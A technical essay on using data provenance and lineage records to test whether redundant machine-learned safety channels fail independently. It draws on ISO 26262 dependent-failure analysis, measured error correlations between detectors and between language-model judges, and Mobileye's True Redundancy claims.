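# Data provenance and lineage records as evidence that redundant learned channels are independent

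## What it means for two learned channels to be independent

Redundancy means giving the same safety task to two or more parallel components, called channels, so that an accident requires more than one failure. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe an early software example, the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310. Two programs run on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs and disconnects if they differ by more than a set threshold.

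Many channels today are machine-learned models. Developers train each one on examples, such as images in which people have marked every pedestrian, rather than writing its decision rules by hand. They may use two such models to monitor the same stretch of road or railway track, hoping that one will catch what the other misses.

A developer who relies on that hope has to defend it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor, who may be a person or a body, judges whether the evidence supports the safety case and accepts or rejects it. When the system has redundant channels, the safety case contains an independence claim, which is the claim that the channels have no common cause of failure that matters.

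### The product rule

Suppose that each of two channels misses an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. The probability that both miss the same obstacle is the probability that channel A misses it, multiplied by the probability that channel B misses it given that A already has:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If a miss by A carries no information about B, the last factor is still 1 in 10,000, and the pair fails once in 100 million cases. This calculation, the product rule, holds only under that condition. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, builds the condition into its vocabulary. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide by the engineering-software company Ansys, defines failures as independent when the probability that they occur together is the product of their separate probabilities, and dependent when it is not.

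At the other extreme, if channel B misses everything A misses, the pair still fails once in 10,000 cases. Real pairs mostly fall somewhere between, and even a little dependence can make the product rule greatly underestimate the failure rate. If one percent of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, the pair fails about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often as the rule predicts.

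Developers have good reason to want their redundant channels to count as independent. ISO 26262 lets them split a safety requirement across redundant elements and develop each to a less stringent level, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. Splitting the validation target also reduces testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on assisted and automated driving, describes how to derive a separate target for each channel, and warns that unaddressed shared failure modes threaten the validity of the result. The independence assumption spares the developer from testing the whole system long enough to observe joint failures, but checking the assumption would require that same test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify the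 independence assumption for software with extremely low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Random and systematic failures

Redundancy works best against random failures. Ansys gives ISO's definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution. For example, two identical resistors on separate circuit boards wear out at different times.

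A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance. Installing the same faulty program on a second computer gives no protection, because both copies fail on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that redundancy brings large gains for hardware because components wear out independently, but that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, whose faults are design faults.

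Faults learned from data are systematic. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) lists faults in the training set among the fault types peculiar to machine learning, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces a model's insufficiencies to limits in its training data or architecture. These faults fit ISO's definition of systematic because the gap in the data exists before the model runs, and a model whose parameters stay fixed in service will normally repeat the same wrong output for the same input. Training involves chance, since most models start from random initial values, so two runs on one dataset can yield models with somewhat different errors. But if the dataset lacks a kind of object, neither training run will include it.

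In service, the apparent randomness of failures comes from which inputs arrive. "Once in 10,000 cases" describes how often the model receives an input it gets wrong. Applying the product rule to two learned channels therefore assumes that the second model is no more likely to fail on inputs the first gets wrong than on any others.

### Common causes and coupling factors

Several channels can fail together in a common-cause failure, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause, inside or outside them. The other kind of dependent failure is the cascading failure, in which one element fails and causes another to fail.

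ISO also defines common mode failure, a common cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. In the standard's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system detects nothing. Voting among learned models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that, on average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

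Engineers search for such causes through dependent failure analysis, which is covered in clause 7 of Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018 edition, marked for revision in 2024). In *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko explain to chip designers that the analysis is meant to reveal dependencies between parts that a design assumes to be separate. Analysts first list the elements that need to be independent. They then look for initiators, which are single root causes that can make several elements fail, and for the coupling factors through which those causes reach more than one element. Finally, they choose measures to prevent or detect the joint failures, verify those measures, and report the remaining risk.

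A coupling factor is a characteristic or relationship that the elements share. On a chip, a voltage spike is an initiator and the shared power line is the coupling factor. In learned channels, a type of pedestrian missing from a set of recordings is an initiator, and the use of those recordings to train both models is the coupling factor.

The standard defines independence more narrowly than everyday usage does. Two elements are independent if no dependent failure between them could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. exida, a safety certification company, explains that under the 2011 edition, elements may share causes of failure and still count as independent, as long as no resulting joint failure violates a safety goal. Two pedestrian detectors that both mistake a statue for a person have a dependent failure, but it may be harmless if the vehicle can stop safely. Two detectors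 that both overlook a child do not meet the definition.

Dependent failure analysis need not produce a number. Young and Walker (2018), in *Qualifying Dependent Failure Analysis Within ISO26262*, mention seven groups of initiators in Part 9 and propose a grading scheme for the analysis. They choose not to use the grade to calculate failure rates, because many of the decisions concern software or the whole system and are systematic rather than random. Their caution applies even more to training data, for which nobody has a failure rate.

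In practice, analysts find hardware couplings first. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives an example of a dependent failure in which two neural networks are fed by one camera, so a corrupted image can defeat both. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a more thorough design for driverless freight trains. Its two channels have different cameras, separate processor boards, separate power supplies and wiring, and no communication with each other. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can still blind both, but the analysts expect at least one channel to notice and report it. The remaining possible source of dependence is that the two image classifiers may judge images "in a similar way". If a test shows that they do, the analysts propose retraining the neural network on a different dataset or changing its structure.

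Two datasets can carry the same fault even if they have different names, different owners and no images in common, so training each channel on a different dataset does not prove that the channels are independent.

### Three ways to share an error

The three cases below are invented and concern the same pair of channels. Model A detects people on a railway track in color video, and model B does so in thermal video. Different companies developed the two models.

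Both companies bought recordings from one measurement campaign, which filmed each scene with a color camera and a thermal camera side by side, so the two cameras recorded the same people. Nobody in a wheelchair crossed the track during the campaign. Neither model had an example to learn from, so both give a low score to a scene in which a wheelchair is stuck on a level crossing.

**A shared labeling workforce.** Here the companies recorded their own video and hired two different labeling firms. Both firms passed the work to the same subcontractor, whose workers are paid by the image and tend to skip people half hidden behind a signal box. Training treats unmarked people as background, so both models learn to ignore a track worker leaning out from behind a box.

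**A shared labeling guideline.** Now the recordings and the workers are all different, but both companies adopted the same labeling guideline, the written instructions for what to mark and how to settle doubtful cases. The workers follow its instruction to mark "every person standing or walking", so nobody marks a person lying on the track. Checking the labels against the guideline finds no mistakes, because every label follows it.

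In the guideline case, comparing image files could not reveal the connection. An investigator would need to know who wrote the instructions or, in the workforce case, who did the labeling. These facts are part of a dataset's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who made or labeled it, and under what instructions. Lineage is the chain of steps and earlier datasets or models from which a dataset or model derives. A shared ancestor of two models is any source, labeler, guideline, tool or model in the lineage of both. The campaign, the subcontractor and the guideline are all shared ancestors of the two models.

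### Three statements that sound alike

In safety arguments, "independent" has at least three meanings: that different teams built the channels, that the channels' data have no shared ancestor, and that the channels' errors are statistically independent. None of these guarantees either of the others.

Having different teams build the channels is organizational separation, which the standards encourage people to call independence. The second half of ISO's definition of independence covers organizational separation of the parties performing an action. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence of the organization that does the checking. Separating the teams keeps one team's carelessness out of the other's work, but it does not make the channels' failures independent.

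In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one requirements specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. On a million random test cases, the programs did very well individually, and six never failed. But joint failures were substantially more frequent than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight versions failed together.

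Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Across 48 accepted programs, two or more versions failed on the same test case 429 times, where independence would predict about 115. The researchers traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification that every agent received. This is the closest measured counterpart to the shared guideline, although the agents' models probably also had training text in common, which the researchers list as a confounder. Redundancy still helped, as the mean number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for three versions that vote. Dependence between channels is therefore a reason to distrust the product rule, but a much weaker reason to give up the second channel.

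**The channels' data have no shared ancestor.** This is a statement about history, and it can be true only to the depth to which someone has traced the lineage. Suppose it is true all the way down. The errors may still coincide, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A person in dark clothes at dusk is difficult to see whichever dataset a camera model learned from. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for software, as Ron and colleagues recount, and concluded that nobody may assume independence as a matter of principle. Write θ(x) for the chance that a separately developed channel fails on input x. Two such channels then fail together with probability

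E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var the variance. The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Say that one input in a thousand is hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each channel fails once in 10,000 cases, but the pair fails once in 100,000, a thousand times the rate that the product rule gives.

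The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for both channels. This assumption holds less well when the channels use different sensors, since dusk affects a thermal camera less than a visible-light one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends different sensor principles for this reason, but notes that these can often minimize common factors, not entirely eliminate them.

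A shared ancestor gives the assessor a specific place to look for a common cause, but it does not prove that the channels share a dangerous error. Two models may both have learned from a large, accurate image collection and gained only competence from it.

**The channels' errors are statistically independent.** This sense of independence concerns the channels' behavior on a stated range of inputs, and it is the one the product rule requires. Researchers can measure it, within the limits set by test size, and language models have done poorly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on forecasting questions, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies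 that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, and the error rates alone cannot show whether the models share an ancestor.

A good test result can also be misleading, because test data have their own provenance. If the test labels for the two railway models follow the same guideline as the training labels, they also mark the person lying on the track as background. Both models then ignore that person, and the test scores both answers as correct.

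## Measuring whether two channels fail on the same inputs

A tester can measure how much two channels' errors depend on each other by running both on the same labeled inputs, recording each channel's failures, and counting how often they coincide. This works well for channels that fail a few percent of the time. When failures are as rare as a safety case requires, measuring dependence this way takes about as many test cases as assuming independence would avoid.

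### The correlation formula

Let X₁ be 1 when channel 1 fails on an input and 0 when it does not, and define X₂ in the same way for channel 2. The average of X₁ over all inputs is the channel's failure probability, p₁, and the average of X₂ is p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both channels fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so here

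Cov(X₁, X₂) = P(both fail) − p₁·p₂

Pearson's correlation coefficient, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Substituting and rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate that the product rule gives for independent channels, and the second is the effect of dependence. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 cases, so p = 0.0001, and ρ is 0.01, which most fields would regard as no correlation. The first term is then one in 100 million and the second is almost exactly one in a million, which matches the earlier example of two channels that share one percent of their misses.

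When both channels have the same failure rate p, dividing the formula by p gives the probability that B fails on an input that A has failed on, which is p + ρ(1 − p). When p is much smaller than ρ, this is nearly ρ, so a correlation of 0.01 means that B fails on about one percent of the inputs A fails on. ρ must be no larger than about p, here 0.0001, to keep the joint failure rate within twice the figure the product rule gives.

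### How many test cases independence saves

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated how much testing an automated vehicle's perception would need with and without assuming that its channels fail independently. For example, a target of 10⁻⁸ means that the pair of channels may fail at most once in 100 million cases.

If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁸, N test cases would show no failure with probability (1 − 10⁻⁸)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸, the tester needs this probability to be below 5%. That requires −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁸, or about 300 million, cases without a failure, and a single failure would raise the number.

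If the assessor grants independence, the tester only has to show that each channel fails less than once in 10,000 cases. Splitting the 5% allowance for error between the two tests leaves 2.5% for each. Each channel then needs −ln(0.025)/10⁻⁴, or about 37,000, test cases, which reduces the total amount of testing by a factor of about 4,000.

The tester could try to justify the assumption by proving that ρ is below 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues use Fisher's standard approximation, which gives an estimate of a correlation near zero a standard error of about 1/√N. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, shrinking the margin of error to 0.0001 takes z²/10⁻⁸ cases, where z depends on the confidence level. For the two-sided 95% interval they describe, z² is 3.84 and N is 384 million. They print 2.706, the value for a one-sided test, which gives 271 million. Either way, the tester is back to needing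 about 300 million cases.

The result holds without Fisher's approximation, which is rough for events this rare. A tester can learn whether B repeats A's failures only from inputs on which A fails. To show that B repeats fewer than one in 10,000 of those failures, the tester needs about 30,000 of them, with B correct on every one. A fails once in 10,000 cases, so collecting 30,000 failures takes about 300 million cases. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's conclusion about life-critical software.

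Settling for a weaker claim does not help much. If an assessor already knew that ρ was 0.01, each channel would have to fail less than once in a million cases to meet the target, and showing this would take about 3.7 million test cases per channel. But showing that B repeats fewer than one percent of A's failures takes about 300 failures of A. At one failure per million cases, collecting them would take about 300 million cases.

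For real roads the numbers are much larger. Gottschalk and colleagues use German traffic deaths in 2019 to estimate that a direct test of better-than-human perception needs at least 1.5 trillion labeled camera images, even under their most favorable assumptions. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labeling would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's annual economic output. Two independent channels would reduce the number of images to 52 million, but if their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the number is 36.9 billion. Correlation also limits the benefit of a third channel. If its failures have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two, all three fail together about a thousandth as often as one channel alone, whereas three independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in a trillion.

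### Experiments with small image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured ρ for real networks. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on two public datasets, the handwritten letters from EMNIST and CIFAR-10's tiny color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. They separately varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, the same architecture, and the same method of drawing random starting weights, and they ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

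Changing the architecture or the starting weights barely affected the error correlation. Networks that shared training images had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Training each network on its own half of the images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 and 0.65, and it stayed there when the architecture and starting weights also differed. The networks trained on separate halves misread about 10% of the letters, so by the formula above each one repeated about 62% of the other's errors. If their errors were independent, each would repeat about 10%.

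Some of this dependence comes from images that are hard for any network, so the researchers sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group the correlation fell to roughly 0.25, but a statistical test still rejected independence. In the groups where the networks were most certain, the correlation was close to 1. These high values probably rest on little data, because networks make few errors where they are certain, but they suggest that two networks tend to share their confident errors, which a monitoring system is least likely to flag.

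The team also tried to reduce the dependence during training by penalizing a network for repeating the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and made the pair almost one percentage point more accurate on the letters. An extreme penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but each network's accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Different views of the same object helped more. The researchers took three-dimensional handwritten digits from 3D-MNIST, rotated them by a different angle for each of five networks, and flattened them into images, as a toy version of five different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24, without any penalty. Each network was only 70% to 82% accurate, but at least one of the five was right in 97% of cases.

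Gottschalk and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, laser scanner and radar. They estimate that the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten. Even the most accurate networks erred on 8% or 9% of their inputs, and nobody knows whether channels that fail once in 10,000 cases would show similar correlations. The "different data" were also two halves of one collection, which shared no images but had the same origin and category definitions.

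### Camera and laser scanner on real roads

A more recent measurement uses full-size detectors and two real sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector on camera images and another on data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Their main test covers 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. For each object, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it.

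The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss 21.3% of the objects. Both missed 31.2%, which gives a correlation ρ of about 0.40. The same calculation for each distance range gives the following values.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
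| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The dependence is weakest close to the vehicle, where a miss is most urgent, but it is still far too strong for the product rule to hold. The miss rates are high because the collection includes distant and mostly hidden objects. They also count misses at single moments, whereas a moving vehicle has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. Cao and colleagues stress that the figures depend on the pair of detectors they chose.

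Distance accounts for part of the overall correlation, since far objects are hard for both sensors. Poor visibility also affects both. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) covers three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on the nuScenes validation recordings, and all six found pedestrians more reliably when less of the person was hidden. Collecting separate training data would not make a hidden pedestrian easier to see. The detectors that Cao and colleagues compared probably also learned from the same nuScenes training recordings, as is usual for detectors scored on this benchmark. Their count cannot separate the effect of shared training data from the effect of conditions that are hard for both sensors.

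### A statistical test for two railway channels

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, by Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (University of Bremen and Technical University of Denmark), uses a different kind of test for a driverless freight train design. The test compares the reasons for the two channels' decisions instead of counting joint failures.

For each test image, an explanation algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer and records them in one grid per channel, with ones for essential pixels and zeros for the rest. After running both channels on the same sequence of images, the tester applies a chi-squared test, which compares how often each combination of values from the two grids occurs with how often it would occur if the values were independent. If the test finds no dependence, the tester concludes that the channels miss obstacles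 independently and multiplies their miss probabilities.

The test does not establish that the two channels fail independently. If the grids are independent, so is anything computed from each grid alone, but whether a channel misses an obstacle also depends on the image. One channel might rely on the outline of a person's legs and the other on the contrast of the clothing. Both could miss someone lying under a gray blanket, even though they look at different pixels. The test can also raise a false alarm, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so some dependence between their grids is a sign that they work.

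Sample size is a problem here too. For two yes-or-no quantities, the chi-squared statistic equals N·ρ², and it must exceed 3.84 for the test to reject independence at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 images, the test will usually miss a correlation below about 0.02. Detecting a correlation of 0.0001 takes 384 million images, the same number as before. Passing the test is therefore evidence only against dependence above a certain size, on images from a particular database.

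The design's safety calculation depends heavily on this step. It assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a pair misses 0.16%. It then combines three such pairs, treating them as independent because their training and image-recognition software differ. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, all three pairs would miss the same one at a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the tolerable 10⁻⁷. A single pair would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so the design meets its target only if the other two pairs both fail alongside it in fewer than about one in 1,300 of those cases.

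The authors prefer to build one channel of each pair from conventional image processing, without machine learning. The experiments above don't measure how strongly such a channel's errors correlate with a network's. The authors also allow a pair of differently trained networks. If the errors of those networks had the correlation of 0.58 that Gottschalk and colleagues found for letters, the pair would miss 2.4% of obstacles, instead of the 0.16% expected if their errors were independent.

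### Correlated errors between language models

Large language models have made it much easier to study shared errors, because many of them answer the same public questions. Developers also use them as redundant checkers, for example by having several vote on whether an answer is acceptable.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The rate was 42.3% on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

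These percentages, like the 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. They are not values of ρ, and they don't show how often both models fail. A pair that seldom fails together could still agree on every shared error. This measure matters for a system that raises an alarm when two answers differ, because it misses matching errors. For two detectors that can only find or miss an obstacle, ρ is the relevant figure.

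Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after allowing for the other factors. Models with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. But accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when their developers and architectures differed. This may be because better models get only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty.

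Kohli (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes. His *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labeled. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39. To express what this costs, Kohli uses the effective sample size, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

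n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ their average correlation. For nine judges at 0.39, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind can never bring it above 1/ρ̄, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts less than one.

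Controlling for how much the human labelers disagreed on each item explained 6.8% of the gap between the two accuracies, and 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. But human disagreement is only a proxy for how difficult an item is for a language model. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On those items, a "shared error" may be a defensible reading that most labelers rejected.

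*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three leading commercial models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The correlation was lower, 0.21, among ten judges built from five smaller open models. The formula gives a similar ratio for the commercial models, since at an error rate of 8%, a ρ of 0.56 makes joint errors a little over seven times as frequent as the product rule gives. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the same ρ would make them about 5,600 times as frequent, so a modest-looking ratio from an ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to how the pair would behave when failures are rare.

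Sampling models repeatedly also does not remove the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for rough numerical estimates, the deviations of one model's repeated answers from their average were practically uncorrelated, so averaging removes them. But errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so a team of 30 models is equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates.

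### From a correlation to its cause

These numbers do not show what the channels share. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges trained from the same open model, with different random seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while leading models from different companies averaged 0.42. Three models from Google's Gemini family were at 0.40. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the smaller models' errors, and their experiment did not identify the cause. Researchers can instead look for traces of shared ancestry in the models' weights or text.

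An assessor needs to know why the channels fail together because a measured correlation holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. The two railway models never saw a wheelchair in training, and if the test recordings also contain none, this shared blind spot contributes nothing to the measured ρ, however large the test is.

Provenance records can reduce the number of test scenes needed by identifying a possible shared cause of failure. Suppose the records show that neither training set contains wheelchairs. The tester can then stage 300 scenes with a wheelchair on the track. If at least one channel detects it in every scene, the joint miss rate for wheelchairs is below 1% with 95% confidence. If wheelchairs appear in one scene in a million, this cause adds less than 10⁻⁸ to the joint failure rate. Establishing the same bound with randomly sampled scenes would take hundreds of millions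 of them. The tester still has to know how often wheelchairs appear, and the result covers only this one cause.

In their experiment with coding agents, Ron and colleagues kept every input on which a program failed, sorted the failures by which of the 15 launch conditions the program had computed wrongly, and compared those conditions with the wording of the specification. Without the exact instructions given to every agent, they could have counted the 429 coincident failures but not explained them. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 had no failure in a million tests, but for any one group this shows only that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

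Analysts can include a known common cause in the safety case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link each event to the factors that influence it and attach probabilities to the links. In its example, a slippery road impairs both steering and braking, so braking is not an independent backup when steering fails. A gap in training data shared by two channels could be added to such a diagram in the same way, if someone recorded which data each channel used.

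Records showing that the training data were entirely separate would still leave part of the correlation unexplained. In the experiment with handwritten letters, giving the networks different images lowered ρ only from 0.71 to 0.58. The remaining correlation may come from the origin and category definitions that the two halves shared, or from letters so badly written that any network would misread them. Better records could rule out the first explanation but not the second.

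## The records an independence claim needs

Mobileye makes chips and software for driver assistance and automated driving. Its True Redundancy design for driverless vehicles has two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye claims that dividing the channels by sensor makes them more independent, in the sense that the probability that both channels miss a critical object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it.

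A claim of independence greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* compares the company's approach with systems that merge all sensor data before building a model of the surroundings. The company argues that each software update to such a system would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data, whereas tens of thousands of hours are enough to show that one of its own channels is accurate enough. Mobileye's 2020 blog post *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives a smaller reduction, from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

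### Where the saving comes from

If two channels fail independently, their probabilities of failing in a given hour can be multiplied, which greatly reduces the testing needed. In the worked case in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, and the goal for an automated vehicle is at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the allowed rate. Validating one channel then takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take about 300 million.

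With channels of this quality, the pair reaches 10 million hours only if the second channel fails in no more than about one in a thousand of the hours in which the first fails, so the goal allows little dependence between them.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, estimates that direct validation would take more than a billion hours. It proposes subsystems that engineers develop independently and assumes only "c-approximate" independence, which allows the joint failure probability to be up to c times the product of the individual failure probabilities. In the worked case above, c can be no larger than 10. This assumption is more realistic than full independence, but someone still has to justify the value of c.

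Mobileye has reasons to expect the channels to fail separately. It runs two development fleets, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, to make sure each channel can drive alone. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye describes its new imaging radar as having "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras. The report also describes separate hardware in Chauffeur, a planned product for consumer cars, where one circuit board handles camera perception and a second board with its own chip handles radar and lidar.

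These are good arguments about sensor and electronics failures. Mud on a lens does not disturb a radar, and Chauffeur's camera and radar-lidar processing do not depend on the same chip. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher, doubted that even the sensors were as independent as Mobileye assumed. In a press article relayed by MacSurfer, he said someone would have to demonstrate the assumptions about lidar and radar in practice, "not just assume them". For trained models, that demonstration would have to include the data.

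### What Mobileye has published about its data

In January 2022, Mobileye announced that it held 200 petabytes of driving footage, equal to 16 million one-minute clips from 25 years of driving, and that it labeled the footage both automatically and with more than 2,500 specialized annotators. Its annual report for 2025 gives higher figures of hundreds of petabytes and thousands of external annotators, and mentions automatic labeling methods in two and three dimensions. The report connects this work with the company's "computer vision engines", which suggests that the labels are for the camera channel, and does not explain who labels the radar and lidar data.

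None of these publications breaks down recordings, labelers or guidelines by channel. The separate fleets come closest, because two vehicles on different drives record different scenes. But Mobileye presents the fleets as a way to develop and test each channel, and does not state that each channel's training data came only from its own fleet. An advertisement for a *Production Annotation Engineer* indicates that the company manages written guidelines and outside vendors' output for its mapping data, but it does not concern the two perception channels. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), the company's newer account of its safety principles, promises transparency about where reasonable risk ends but does not discuss training data.

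The public material is not enough to decide whether Mobileye's channels share anything. The missing details do not show that they do, since companies rarely publish their contracts with labeling firms, and Mobileye may keep complete records that it shows to customers and regulators.

VSI Labs (2019), a research firm, describes several ways Mobileye's camera system estimates distance. One is a neural network called Range Net, which its developers trained with measurements from a range sensor such as lidar, radar or a depth-sensing camera. If lidar supplied the distances, the camera network could have learned any systematic error in those measurements as correct. An assessor would want to ask which sensor the developers used for the finished product and whether the radar-lidar channel learned from the same recordings, because the description establishes neither.

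### Breaking the claim into parts

The claim that the channels have no shared data causes is too broad to check as a single statement, because data can connect two models in several ways and each way requires a different record.

| Part of the claim | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Raw recordings | A log of recording sessions (vehicle, date, place, sensors), with the session from which each training example comes |
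| Public datasets | A list of every outside dataset, with its release and the subset used, including copies under other names |
| Labeling vendor and actual workforce | Contracts and subcontracts, and a log that ties each batch to the site and the coded identities of the people who labeled it |
| Guideline and its earlier versions | Every version with its date, the document its writers started from, and the batches to which it applied |
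| Labeling tools and pre-labeling models | The tool's version, a note for each label of whether a person or a model drew it first, and the training data of any such model |
| Pretrained base models | The exact file of starting weights, and a list of the data behind it |
| Synthetic data | The simulator or generator and its version, its library of objects, and the real data that went into building it |

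These records matter because data take the place of a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data specify what it means for a learned component to function correctly. Two models that share labels or labeling rules are therefore in much the same position as the coding agents that all worked from one flawed specification.

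For several parts of an independence claim, the record that is easiest to obtain is not sufficient. Developers often identify files by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Comparing hashes shows whether both channels used the same image file, because identical files have the same hash. It can't link a camera frame to a lidar scan of the same street at the same moment, because the files' contents differ. Linking them requires the log of recording sessions.

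A labeling contract names the firm that receives the money, but not necessarily the subcontractor or freelancers who do the work. To establish who labeled the data, an assessor needs the subcontracts or the work logs. The logs can identify people by code instead of by name, as long as each person has the same code in both channels' records. This is hard to arrange when two companies keep the records.

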